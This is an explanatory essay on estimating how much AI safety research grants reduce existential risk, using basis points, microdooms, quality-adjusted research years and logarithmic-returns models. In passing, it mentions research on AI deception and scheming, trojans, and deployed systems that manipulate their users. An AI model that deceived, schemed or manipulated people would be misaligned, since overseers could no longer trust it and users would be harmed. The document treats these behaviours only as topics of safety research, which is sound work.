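# Converting AI safety research outputs into reductions in existential risk

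## What do "basis point" and "microdoom" measure?

Basis points and microdooms measure how much a grant for AI safety research reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is an event, such as human extinction, after which humanity's long-term prospects never recover. A basis point is a fall of 1 in 10,000 in that probability, and a microdoom is a fall of 1 in 1,000,000. Many of the foundations and private donors that fund this research care most about existential catastrophe, so some of them, and some of the researchers who advise them, state a grant's effect in these units.

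Suppose a funder has $100,000 and three applicants. One wants to write papers on detecting deception in language models, one wants to build a software tool for testing models, and one wants to fund an extra place on a training programme they run. Real grant rounds are about this mixed. A 2026 round of $1 million for projects that reduce existential risk from AI offers $5,000 to $50,000 per successful application, and Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page lists career changes among what it will fund.

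The funder could count papers, users and graduates, but would then have to decide how many papers equal one graduate. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a study for the charity evaluator SoGive, NunoSempere (2026) recommends quality-adjusted counts of research papers, insights and mentoring, but concedes that comparing them requires either a scale of relative values or a direct estimate of the risk reduced. Risk reduction is the natural candidate for a common unit because all three applicants claim to deliver it.

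Measuring grants in microdooms also lets donors compare them without agreeing on how valuable the future is. One donor may think the future could hold 10^20 people and another 10^40, so they will disagree greatly about what a microdoom is worth. They can still agree that one grant averts twice as many microdooms as another.

### Which catastrophes count

Existential risk is the probability of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His definition, which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page reproduces, covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

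So extinction is one case among several. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists three others:

- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches anything close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could have had
- flawed realization, where it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair
- subsequent ruination, where it gets there with good prospects and then loses them for good

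In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives more concrete examples: a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the population the Earth can support.

In 2021 Linch Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, what they would pay to remove one basis point of existential risk. When readers questioned the definition, Zhang specified how drastic a loss must be to count. An outcome counts if it permanently keeps the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of its potential. Extinction is 0% on this scale, and a future full of suffering can fall below zero. A permanent dictatorship that leaves humanity with a fifth of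 the value it could have had also counts, even if nobody dies.

The choice of definition changes the total risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI brings a 3% chance of extinction and a separate 2% chance of permanent dictatorship. A funder who counts only extinction counts 300 basis points of risk, while one who uses Zhang's definition counts 500. A project that makes the dictatorship 0.01 percentage points less likely averts one basis point for the second funder and none for the first.

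Greaves takes a different benchmark, namely the value one can expect the future to have. Expected value is an average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write *V* for the value of the future, *C* for the event in question and *X* for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. In the version Greaves leans towards, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α · (E[V] − E_X[V])

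where the subscripts mean "supposing that this event happened" and α is some large fraction. In words: *C* must destroy more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, and accepts that the line is somewhat arbitrary.

The subscript limits the formula to what an event causes, excluding what it only reveals. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When the public finds out, everyone's expectations for the future collapse, but the discovery is only evidence of a catastrophe that happened earlier. The same distinction applies to grants. A paper showing that AI is less dangerous than people feared will lower its readers' estimates of the risk, but it averts no microdooms unless somebody acts differently because of it.

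Everyday usage is looser. People in the field quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of whichever outcome the speaker means.

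### Absolute changes, relative changes and time

Both units measure the difference between two probabilities:

risk averted = P(catastrophe without the grant) − P(catastrophe with the grant)

If the difference is 0.0001, the grant has averted one basis point, and if it is 0.000001, it has averted one microdoom. A grant that does harm gets a negative number. "Basis point" comes from finance, where it means a hundredth of a percentage point. "Microdoom" was coined on a forum, and Nikola Jurkovic used it in simple models of what one more career in AI safety achieves.

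The last column of this table prices each change at $100 million per basis point, the lower end of the range Zhang gave in 2021. This price is only an example.

| Change in probability | Percentage points | Basis points | Microdooms | Cost at $100M per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | $100 million |
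| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | $100,000 |

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the probability of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay on Ord's book, reports that about ten percentage points of that come from unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours. On Ord's figures, then, the most AI risk that could be averted is about 1,000 basis points, or 100,000 microdooms.

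Bostrom treats the probability of an existential catastrophe as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. It is not a frequency that anyone could count. A microdoom is thus a very small change in a reasonable judgement, and two careful people can disagree about its size without either making an arithmetic error.

People often confuse relative and absolute changes in risk. Suppose a research programme cuts a 5% risk by 1%. If the 1% is relative, the risk falls to 4.95%, a reduction of 5 basis points. Someone who reads it as one percentage point will record a fall to 4%, or 100 basis points, and overstate the programme's effect twentyfold.

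The conversion also depends on the starting risk. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a student at the University of Pennsylvania, includes a calculator that assumes a relative cut of 5% in AI risk each time cumulative research effort doubles. The calculator started from a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, so one doubling reduced the risk by about 4 basis points. The post attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but in May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. With that starting risk and the same 5% relative cut, one doubling reduces the risk by 125 basis points, about 33 times as much.

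The size of a reduction also depends on whether it is measured for one hazard or for total risk. Suppose an asteroid has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity this century, and everything else poses an independent one-in-six risk. Deflecting the asteroid removes one basis point of asteroid risk, but total risk falls by only 0.83 of a basis point, because in one case out of six something else destroys humanity's prospects anyway. If the background risk were 90%, total risk would fall by only a tenth of a basis point.

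The value of a basis point also depends on the period over which risk is measured. When a reader asked, Zhang settled on catastrophes within the next 100 years, to match Ord's figures. But lowering this century's risk by one basis point doesn't necessarily lower the risk over all time by the same amount. Suppose the risk is one in six in every century. Humanity then survives ten centuries with probability (5/6)^10, or about 16%. Lowering only the first century's risk by one basis point raises that probability by (5/6)^9 × 0.0001, or about 0.19 of a basis point. Over a hundred centuries, the gain is roughly one in a trillion. The two measures almost coincide if nearly all the danger falls in this century and later ones are safe, and people who price grants per basis point usually assume something like this.

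### From a grant to a number of microdooms

The effect of a grant can be written as a product:

risk averted per dollar = outputs per dollar × counterfactual share × risk reduction per output

An output is a paper, a tool or a trained researcher. A funder can work out outputs per dollar from the applicant's budget and track record. The counterfactual share, which is the part of the output that would not have happened without the grant, is harder to estimate. The Pennsylvania student's calculator uses 30% for a new researcher because somebody else might have filled the job, and the post describes that figure as a judgement call with no measurement behind it. The share must still lie between 0 and 1, whereas the last factor, the conversion factor, which is the main subject here, has no such convenient limits.

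Funders almost always use both units for expected reductions in risk. Suppose a paper has a 1% chance of leading to a method that AI companies adopt, and the method would lower existential risk by one basis point. The paper then averts 1% of a basis point in expectation, or one microdoom, even though it will very probably avert nothing. Bostrom argues that such small reductions matter because so many future lives are at stake. He conservatively estimates that 10^16 human lives could still be lived on Earth, so cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point, or 0.01 microdoom, would be worth 100 million lives in expectation.

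The simplest way to estimate the product is a Fermi estimate, which means breaking an unknown quantity into factors, guessing each one roughly, and multiplying the guesses. The web tool in *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* does this for one person's technical work, using that person's beliefs about AI and AI safety. To simplify the calculation, it treats progress in AI and progress in safety as independent, an approximation its maker calls vastly inaccurate.

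A Monte Carlo simulation replaces each guess with a range. A computer draws a value at random from every range, multiplies them, repeats this thousands of times and reports how the answers spread. NunoSempere's figures for the AI safety community show why the spread is worth having:

- the community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%
- it has 300 to 10,000 members
- each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year
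- the average career so far has lasted 3 to 7 years

Multiplying the most favourable ends of all four ranges gives a cost of about $0.3 million per basis point, and multiplying the least favourable ends gives $10.5 billion. NunoSempere reports a narrower interval of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, because four independent guesses will seldom all be wrong in the same direction. The top of that interval is still about 700 times the bottom, and most of the spread comes from the first line.

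An estimate like this one gives the average effect, which is the total divided by the number of people. A funder deciding on one more grant needs the marginal effect, which is what the next person adds, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 researchers have together averted 100 basis points, an average of 10 microdooms each. Suppose also that the field averted the same amount of risk each time it doubled in size, starting from a single researcher. It has doubled about ten times, so each doubling averted about 10 basis points, and researcher number 1,001 adds only about 1.4 microdooms.

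Back to the funder with $100,000. At $100 million per basis point a microdoom costs $1 million, so the grant has to avert 0.1 microdoom, a change of 1 in 10 million. If AI risk stands at 10%, the grant must bring it down to 9.99999%. (At that price the entire $1 million round on Manifund's page needs to avert a single microdoom.)

If the money buys two papers and the counterfactual share is 30%, it produces 0.6 of a paper that would not otherwise exist, and each paper must avert about 0.17 microdoom, or 1 in 6 million. If it instead buys one training place with the same share, the trainee must avert about 0.33 microdoom over a whole career. The training place is the better purchase only if one trainee averts more risk than two papers.

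## How are papers, tools and trained researchers put on one scale?

Most models first convert every output into an intermediate unit, such as a year of useful research, and then estimate that unit's effect on existential risk. Without this step, a funder deciding whether one trainee averts more risk than two papers would have to compare two guesses about changes of one in several million. The quality-adjusted counts of papers that NunoSempere recommends are also an intermediate unit.

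A funder can check much of the first step. For example, a training programme can find out how many of its graduates still do research three years later, but nobody can measure how many microdooms those graduates averted.

An intermediate unit, such as a useful research year, also lets the funder postpone or sometimes avoid estimating the most disputed number, which is how much risk reduction each unit produces. For example, if student stipends produce twice as many useful research years per dollar as a summer course, and every such year lowers risk by the same amount, the stipends also avert twice as many microdooms per dollar, whether a year is worth ten microdooms or a thousandth of one. The funder needs the conversion factor only to compare research with something else, such as a lobbying campaign, or to decide whether research is worth funding at all. However, the unit has to capture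 every difference in quality between years, so how to weight them is still open to dispute.

### From an output to its use

A paper typically lowers risk when its result is correct, the result bears on some way in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the people who build advanced systems act on it. The earlier example gave a paper a 1% chance of leading to a method that AI companies adopt. That 1% could consist of

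- an 80% chance that the result holds up
- a 25% chance, if it does, that it applies to the systems that matter
- a 5% chance, given both, that a developer uses it.

The figures are invented, but they suggest where to look for evidence. A perfect replication would raise the first figure from 80% to 100% and the product by only a quarter, while changing the 5% to 0.5% or 50% would divide or multiply the product by ten.

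For a tool, the funder must estimate how many people will use it and how much time it will save them. Suppose 200 safety researchers use the applicant's testing software for three years and each saves 40 hours a year. That makes 24,000 hours, or 12 working years of 2,000 hours. If there is a 70% chance that somebody else would have built an equally good tool, the funder should count only 3.6 of those years. Even that is too high if the time saved was on chores that weren't holding up the researchers' work.

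Testing software may also catch a dangerous behaviour before a company releases a model, and hours saved do not measure that benefit. To estimate it, the funder needs to know how often the software catches failures that other checks would have missed, and how bad those failures would have been.

To value a trained person, a funder estimates how many years they will work, how able they are and how relevant their work will be to safety. Someone who studies deception in language models for ten years contributes more to safety than an equally able colleague who leaves after two years to make chatbots faster. Most trainees never become professional researchers, so the funder also has to multiply by the chance that this person will.

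### Quality-adjusted research years

The most detailed attempt to combine these estimates is a set of models from 2023 for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* sets out the models for students. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, who does the work now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. (Adversarial robustness means keeping a model from failing on inputs that somebody designed to fool it.)

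Other work counts for more or less than one. Over a 60-year period the model gives each participant

QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt

where *t* is the number of years from now and the weights are as follows.

| Symbol | Weight | Values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| s | scientist-equivalence: worth of an hour of this person's work against a research scientist's | professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
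| a | research ability | 1 for the average machine learning researcher |
| h | research labour | 1 for a full working year |
| r | relevance of the topic | adversarial robustness 1, trojans 10, topics that CAIS considers of limited relevance 0 |
| p | productivity relative to the person's peak | about 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| d | time discount | falls by 20% a year |
| k | probability of still working in AI | falls over the career |

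A programme's benefit is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) its participants produce with the programme, minus the number they would produce without it.

In the post's first, simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years, and the model covers the 58 years after that. They work on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant without it. Leaving out the other adjustments, each student yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs and all ten yield 11.6, so $1 million would buy 58 QARYs.

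With only the 20% discount added, the 58 years of research are worth about 2.9 years of research today, so $1 million buys 2.9 QARYs, a twentieth as many as before. Under this discount, even an endless career starting today is worth less than five years of research done now.

In this table, the "early" count leaves out the full models' weights for productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the time discount, and the "final" count includes them. The last two rows are baselines in which the funder simply pays somebody to work on trojans.

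| Programme | Cost | Early QARYs | Final QARYs | Final QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 900 | 17 | 340 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | – | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | – | 8.7 | 35 |

The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day programme with a scholarship for selected high-school students. The last three adjustments cut its total about seventyfold because its cost per participant was very high and its participants were the furthest from doing research. The same adjustments cut the stipends' total about fiftyfold. They cut the student group's total only twentyfold because some of its members were already PhD students.

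#### How solid are the weights?

The case for the 20% discount is that research fields often grow exponentially at first, so one good researcher matters far more among 3 than among 300. CAIS's modellers consider even 30% plausible. Others think the most useful safety research will require more advanced models than exist today, in which case waiting does little harm and may help. The choice of discount changes every total but affects the ranking less, because most of the student programmes produce researchers at about the same time. The exception is the student group, which comes first if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low.

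In a 2026 Anthropic experiment relevant to the same weight, AI agents searched for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure. On deception, the agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than ideas from experienced researchers did, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. If agents can do such work cheaply, a human research year in the 2030s may be worth even less than the discount implies. However, the experiment used problems with a measurable score, and automated search is better suited to these than to deciding what to measure.

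The weights for relevance are less reliable. The post acknowledges that two plausible views of these weights could lead to estimates of a programme's results that differ by a factor of 1,000. In the model, a 10% chance of moving a student from an irrelevant topic to one with weight 100 counts as much as a 1% chance of moving them to one with weight 1,000. People disagree about these weights by factors of ten or more.

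Most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which the modellers then adjusted for consistency. Atlas's key organisers were too busy to discuss its figures, so the modellers leaned towards optimism to compensate. They tested how the results responded to changes in costs, job prospects and the gap between scientists and other staff. Only changing that gap moved any programme's result by a factor of three or more, and it did so only for the student group. But the test changed job prospects by just a third, which is small given how hard it is to guess what careers undergraduates will choose.

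#### Why one funded year counts as 84

A reader of the post found it hard to believe that paying one scientist or one PhD student could yield "87 or 8" adjusted years. They expected much less, and wondered whether the model was counting people whom the scientist would go on to mentor. The reader slightly misremembered the table, which gives 84 QARYs for one year of a scientist and 8.7 for five years of a PhD student.

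The modellers replied that it wasn't. They had assumed a scientist with ten times the average ability, on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which makes 100 QARYs for one year's work. Discounting within the year takes off a little over 10%, and productivity slightly below the peak brings the figure to 84. For the PhD student they gave a rough product:

100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (scientist-equivalence) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discount) = 12.5

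They attribute the remaining gap to rounding in these rough inputs. The discount can't close it, because at 20% a year the average over five years is 0.6, which would raise the product to 15.

The reply explains the arithmetic well enough but doesn't justify the two factors of ten, which account for nearly all of the result. Another reader searched the published code, found every ability setting equal to 1, and asked where the ten came from. The comparison with other programmes depends on that number. If the funded scientist is eight times as able as the average, instead of ten, $1 million buys about 134 QARYs this way, and the student group becomes more cost-effective than direct funding.

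The baseline also assumes that without the money the scientist would do nothing relevant. A scientist who would otherwise have worked on a topic with weight 5 adds only 42 QARYs. Grants often go to people who already work on safety, so this assumption will overstate the value of many real applications.

#### Where the models stop

The CAIS models estimate that $50,000 in stipends buys 17 QARYs, but they don't estimate how much a QARY reduces existential risk. Their results are consistent with a QARY averting one microdoom, a millionth of a microdoom, or none.

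A funder can still use these figures to work out what a QARY would have to achieve. At the earlier example price of $1 million per microdoom, stipends are worth funding if each QARY averts at least 1/340 of a microdoom, or about 0.003. For Atlas the threshold is 1/4.7, or 0.21. A funder who thinks a QARY averts 0.05 microdooms should fund the stipends but not Atlas. People who estimate how many microdooms such work averts usually start from an estimate for the whole field. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* does this, and estimates that one extra career averts 49 microdooms.

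Before taking that step a funder should check that both halves of the calculation use the same unit. The Pennsylvania student's calculator, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, also counts "quality-adjusted researcher-years", but it adjusts them for little except seniority. A new researcher counts as 0.30 of an average one for two years, 0.70 for the next two and 0.80 after that. The 0.30 comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. A career of 3.6 years is then worth 0.6 + 1.12, or about 1.7 adjusted years, out of a field total of roughly 15,000. (The career is so short because the calculator ends it when AI reaches human level, on a forecast that turned out to date from 2023.)

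Dividing the funded scientist's 84 QARYs by this 15,000 would make one year's work appear to be 0.56% of everything the field has done. On the calculator's own scale, that work would count as at most 0.8 of a year, or about 0.005%. The mistake inflates the grant a hundredfold and can't be detected from the names of the two units.

### Rating a paper's bearing on existential risk

QARYs suit training programmes better than papers because they measure labour. A scientist of average ability who spends half a year on a trojans paper produces about five QARYs, even if the paper is wrong and nobody reads it.

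In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) examine a paper's content rather than count anything. Researchers fill in an "x-risk sheet" of 15 questions about their own work, including which hazards it affects directly, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. For other questions, they tick a box if the work has a particular weakness, such as relying on strong theoretical assumptions or human supervision. One box is for methods that greatly reduce a system's capability or are expensive for its developer. Without regulation, competition may keep companies from using such methods even if they work well.

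Two other questions on the sheet are how the work could make dangers arrive sooner and whether any practical system could ever greatly outperform humans at the task. The second question is meant to identify research that a future human-level AI would make obsolete. No single answer determines whether a paper matters for existential risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika object to requiring a direct link from a paper to a failure it prevents. They argue that accidents in other industries rarely have one root cause, and that safety depends on diffuse factors such as an organisation's culture or the cost of adding a safety feature. For example, a paper that makes it cheaper to detect anomalies (unusual inputs or behaviour) may fix no particular failure but still lead many future developers to include a detector.

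This is a fair criticism of the chain from correctness to relevance to use, at least if "use" means copying a method into a product. But diffuse effects are even harder for a funder to quantify. The paper's risk equation, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, doesn't help with this, because its multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact.

The scheme comes closest to measurement in a table that gives twelve research problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness is how little others have explored the problem, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. Research on honest AI gets three, three and two dots, in that order. Transparency, meaning work on understanding what goes on inside models, gets three, one and one.

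To convert these dot ratings to microdooms, a funder would have to replace the importance dots with a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe, the tractability dots with the chance that this particular paper produces the progress, and the neglectedness dots with the share of that progress that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The dots don't contain that information because they only rank problems.

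Comparing the dot ratings with the CAIS models, on which Hendrycks advised, shows how much information the dots leave out. Trojans research has the same ratings as adversarial robustness, plus one more dot for neglectedness, but the models treat it as ten times as relevant. If every dot were worth a factor of ten, work on honest AI, which has three more dots than transparency, would be a thousand times as valuable as work on transparency. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a dot must be worth different amounts in different parts of the ratings.

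### Do AI developers use outside safety research?

Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so the value of outside work depends heavily on whether those companies use it. The public evidence comes mostly from documents the companies publish and from reviews of those documents. It shows that they use some outside work, but it doesn't include a rate that a funder could use instead of the invented 5%.

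Testing offers the clearest cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers reported about tests of their models. In one case, the only tests for deception and scheming came from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and resembled tests in a 2024 technical paper. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. A commitment is weaker evidence than a completed test, and a test averts risk only if the developer would change its plans after a bad result.

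Safeguards are harder to trace from paper to product. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body, lists common ways of limiting what a model can do, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making the model "unlearn" specific knowledge afterwards. Both academics and the companies' own researchers work on these techniques, so a funder can't tell from their common use whose work was decisive. Because people can get round these methods by giving the knowledge back to the model later, as the report also warns, a paper can be widely used and still avert little risk.

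AI developers can use safety research very soon after it is published. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* cites the system card (a developer's description of a model and its safety tests) for Claude Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model. Anthropic used several techniques to find misaligned behaviour, including activation verbalizers, which turn a model's internal states into text, and an analysis of patterns in those states that correspond to emotions and personas. Both were very recent, and the paper on emotions had appeared only that April.

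The post's writer had begun to think that only a handful of companies and governments could still make a difference, and became considerably more hopeful after reading the card. That hope seems justified about how quickly research can be adopted, but less so about what outsiders can achieve, because a method can reach a system card quickly when the developer's own staff invented it. A funder weighing an outside grant would want cases where the company had no part in the research.

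The value of outside research also depends on what companies study themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that corporate research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, has declined. An outside paper on alignment will find expert readers inside the companies, but those readers might have produced the same result themselves. In an invented example, an alignment paper with a 10% chance of use and a 20% counterfactual share scores 2%, while a paper on how deployed systems manipulate their users, with a 3% chance of use and an 80% counterfactual share, scores 2.4%. The second score assumes that the researchers can get the data they need, and *Real-World Gaps* recommends giving outside researchers more access to such data.

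Adoption is also likely to be uneven. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones will. The post also claims that this could leave the world worse off, but uneven adoption is enough to change an estimate even if that claim is wrong. Suppose three of five leading developers adopt a method, and the other two account for 80% of the risk. The method then covers 20% of the risk, but a funder who counts companies would put it at 60%.

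## How is the whole field's effect on risk shared out?

A funder who follows one paper from result to adoption has to multiply several small chances, each hard to judge. The funder can instead make a top-down estimate, starting with how much existential risk the whole field of AI safety removes and assigning a share of it to one person or grant. NunoSempere prefers this approach for technical AI safety because the whole community's effect is large enough to have an intuition about, while one researcher's chance of averting a catastrophe is so small that it is hard to picture.

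The simplest way to share out the total is to divide it equally. If 350 people have together removed 10 percentage points of risk, each has averted an average of 286 microdooms. But the next grant pays for an additional person, who will probably find that others have already taken the easiest problems.

### Jurkovic's three models

Nikola Jurkovic's 2023 estimate of 49 microdooms per extra career allows for this. The model behind it has three inputs:

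- *n*, the number of people who work on AI safety now
- *N*, an "ideal" size for the field, much larger than *n*
- *R*, the absolute fall in existential risk if the field grows from nothing to the ideal size

Jurkovic assumes that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce:

risk averted by n people = R × ln n / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero for one person and *R* for *N* people. The slope of this curve gives the effect of one more person:

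marginal reduction = R / (n ln N)

With *R* at 20 percentage points, *n* at 350 and *N* at 100,000, the marginal figure is 0.2 / (350 × 11.51), or 49.6 microdooms, which Jurkovic gives as 49. The average in the same model is *R* ln *n* / (*n* ln *N*), or about 290 microdooms. This is ln *n* times the marginal figure, or 5.9 times for 350 people, so a funder who divides the total by the headcount overstates the effect of the next career almost sixfold.

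The result depends heavily on *R* and *n* and hardly at all on *N*. Halving *R* halves the result. One reader of the estimate wondered whether an extra person should count for less if the ideal field had 10 million members. In the formula they do, but only a little, with the figure falling from 49.6 to 35.

Jurkovic's second model drops diminishing returns and looks at differences between people. It assumes that the current 350 have removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that their contributions follow a Pareto distribution, a very lopsided curve on which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The median person then averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269, while the mean is 286. More than nine people in ten are below average. (These percentiles are a bit less lopsided than a 90% share implies. A Pareto distribution with exactly that share and the same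 mean has a median of about 25 and a 90th percentile of about 118.)

A funder who can't identify the outliers should use the mean, since any applicant might be one. But 286 is 10 percentage points divided by 350, so it is another average effect and isn't comparable to the 49.

The third model assumes that existential risk falls linearly by a total of 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, so each added person reduces risk by about 10 microdooms. This is lower than the logarithmic model's 49, even though the third model has no diminishing returns, because the logarithmic curve is steep when the field is small.

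Jurkovic calls the three models extremely naive but concludes from all of them that one more professional averts at least one microdoom. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because each model starts from a guess that the field removes, or could remove, 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. If the true figures were a hundredth of that, the results would be 0.5, 2.9 and 0.1 microdooms. The guess of 20 points also requires a high starting risk. Jurkovic says the models assume a risk from AI of more than 20%, so someone who accepts Ord's 10% can't use that guess.

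### How much has the field achieved?

NunoSempere's benchmark starts from a much smaller total: 0.01 to 2 percentage points of risk, removed by 300 to 10,000 people.

The lower end of the first range reflects a reduction that isn't completely insignificant. NunoSempere thinks the reduction is definitely below 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper bound. For the headcount, the careers charity 80,000 Hours had counted 100 to 800 full-time workers in 2022, organisation by organisation. NunoSempere raised the upper end to 10,000 because interest has grown since then and some useful research goes by other names.

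The community has averted 100 to 20,000 microdooms. Dividing the lowest total by the largest headcount gives 0.01 per person, and dividing the highest total by the smallest headcount gives 67. Using the geometric mean of each range gives an average of about 0.8 per person. But if returns are logarithmic, the next person to join a community of about 1,700, the geometric mean of the headcount range, averts only 0.11.

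In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, 350 people have already removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, five times the top of NunoSempere's range. SoGive, the evaluator that commissioned the benchmark, suspected that the true reduction could be above that range and the community smaller, either of which would raise the effect per person. Neither side has measured the total reduction. Both rely on intuition, and their estimates don't overlap even though both people know the field well.

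The benchmark also counts only good effects, though NunoSempere acknowledges that the community may have done net harm, for example by drawing unscrupulous investors' attention to how powerful AI could become.

### Why would returns be logarithmic?

Jurkovic's formula is convenient, but it also has a justification, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem stays unsolved until people have done some fixed amount of work, and nobody knows that amount even to within a factor of ten. The problem might take 10 researchers or 10,000.

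The simplest way to express this ignorance is to treat every doubling of the difficulty as equally likely, between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. (Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution.) The chance that *z* units of work are enough is then the part of that range, on a logarithmic scale, that lies below *z*:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The next unit of work adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)) to the chance. If *x* is one researcher, *y* is *N* researchers and a solution removes *R* of risk, this is exactly Jurkovic's model. So *N* is the hardest the problem could be, as well as the ideal size of the field.

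On this reading, the estimate also depends heavily on the width of the range. If somebody were sure that AI safety needs between 100 and 1,000 researchers, the next career after the 350th would avert about 250 microdooms, five times Jurkovic's figure. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against the extreme case, in which people settle on a single best guess of the difficulty, notice that the field is just short of it, and conclude that a final push is worth nearly as much as a whole solution. The wider the uncertainty, the less likely any given push is to be decisive. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work probably won't make the difference but that a small chance can still justify it.

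The figure is higher if people would recognise a solution but haven't seen one, because this implies that the problem needs more work than has been done so far. Cotton-Barratt removes the part of the range below *z* and spreads the probability over the rest, so the next unit adds 1 / (z × ln(y/z)). With Jurkovic's numbers, this doubles the estimated effect of a marginal career to about 100 microdooms. The adjustment applies only if AI safety is one problem with a recognisable solution, which many researchers would dispute.

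Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many separate problems. As evidence, he cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has followed a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that this may have other causes.

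This is reasonable evidence about discoveries but weaker evidence about risk, because a field can steadily produce first-rate papers without making a catastrophe any less likely.

### Where the logarithm fails

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic at the very start of a field and lower near its end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of leading contributors with the number of all contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety is arguably still young. If Jurkovic's *R* and *N* stay the same and the benefit grows with the square root of the workforce, the next career after the 350th averts 17 microdooms instead of 49.6. The existing 350 people then account for only 1.2 percentage points of risk reduction, and much more of the reduction comes from later people. Beyond about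 3,000 people, an extra career is worth more on the square-root curve than on the logarithmic one.

The start of Jurkovic's curve is hard to believe. Every tenfold increase in people removes 4 percentage points of risk, so growing from one person to ten reduced risk as much as growing from 10,000 to 100,000 would. This doesn't matter much for the slope at 350 people, but it does matter when the curve is used to calculate the field's total or average effect.

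Partial knowledge of the difficulty also bends the curve. If any solution includes a large, predictable task, such as testing every advanced system before release, then less work than that task requires can't succeed by itself. A slow method that is sure to work bends the curve in the other direction, because the chance of success jumps once enough work has been done to complete that method. If the problem may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt multiplies everything by the probability that it can be solved.

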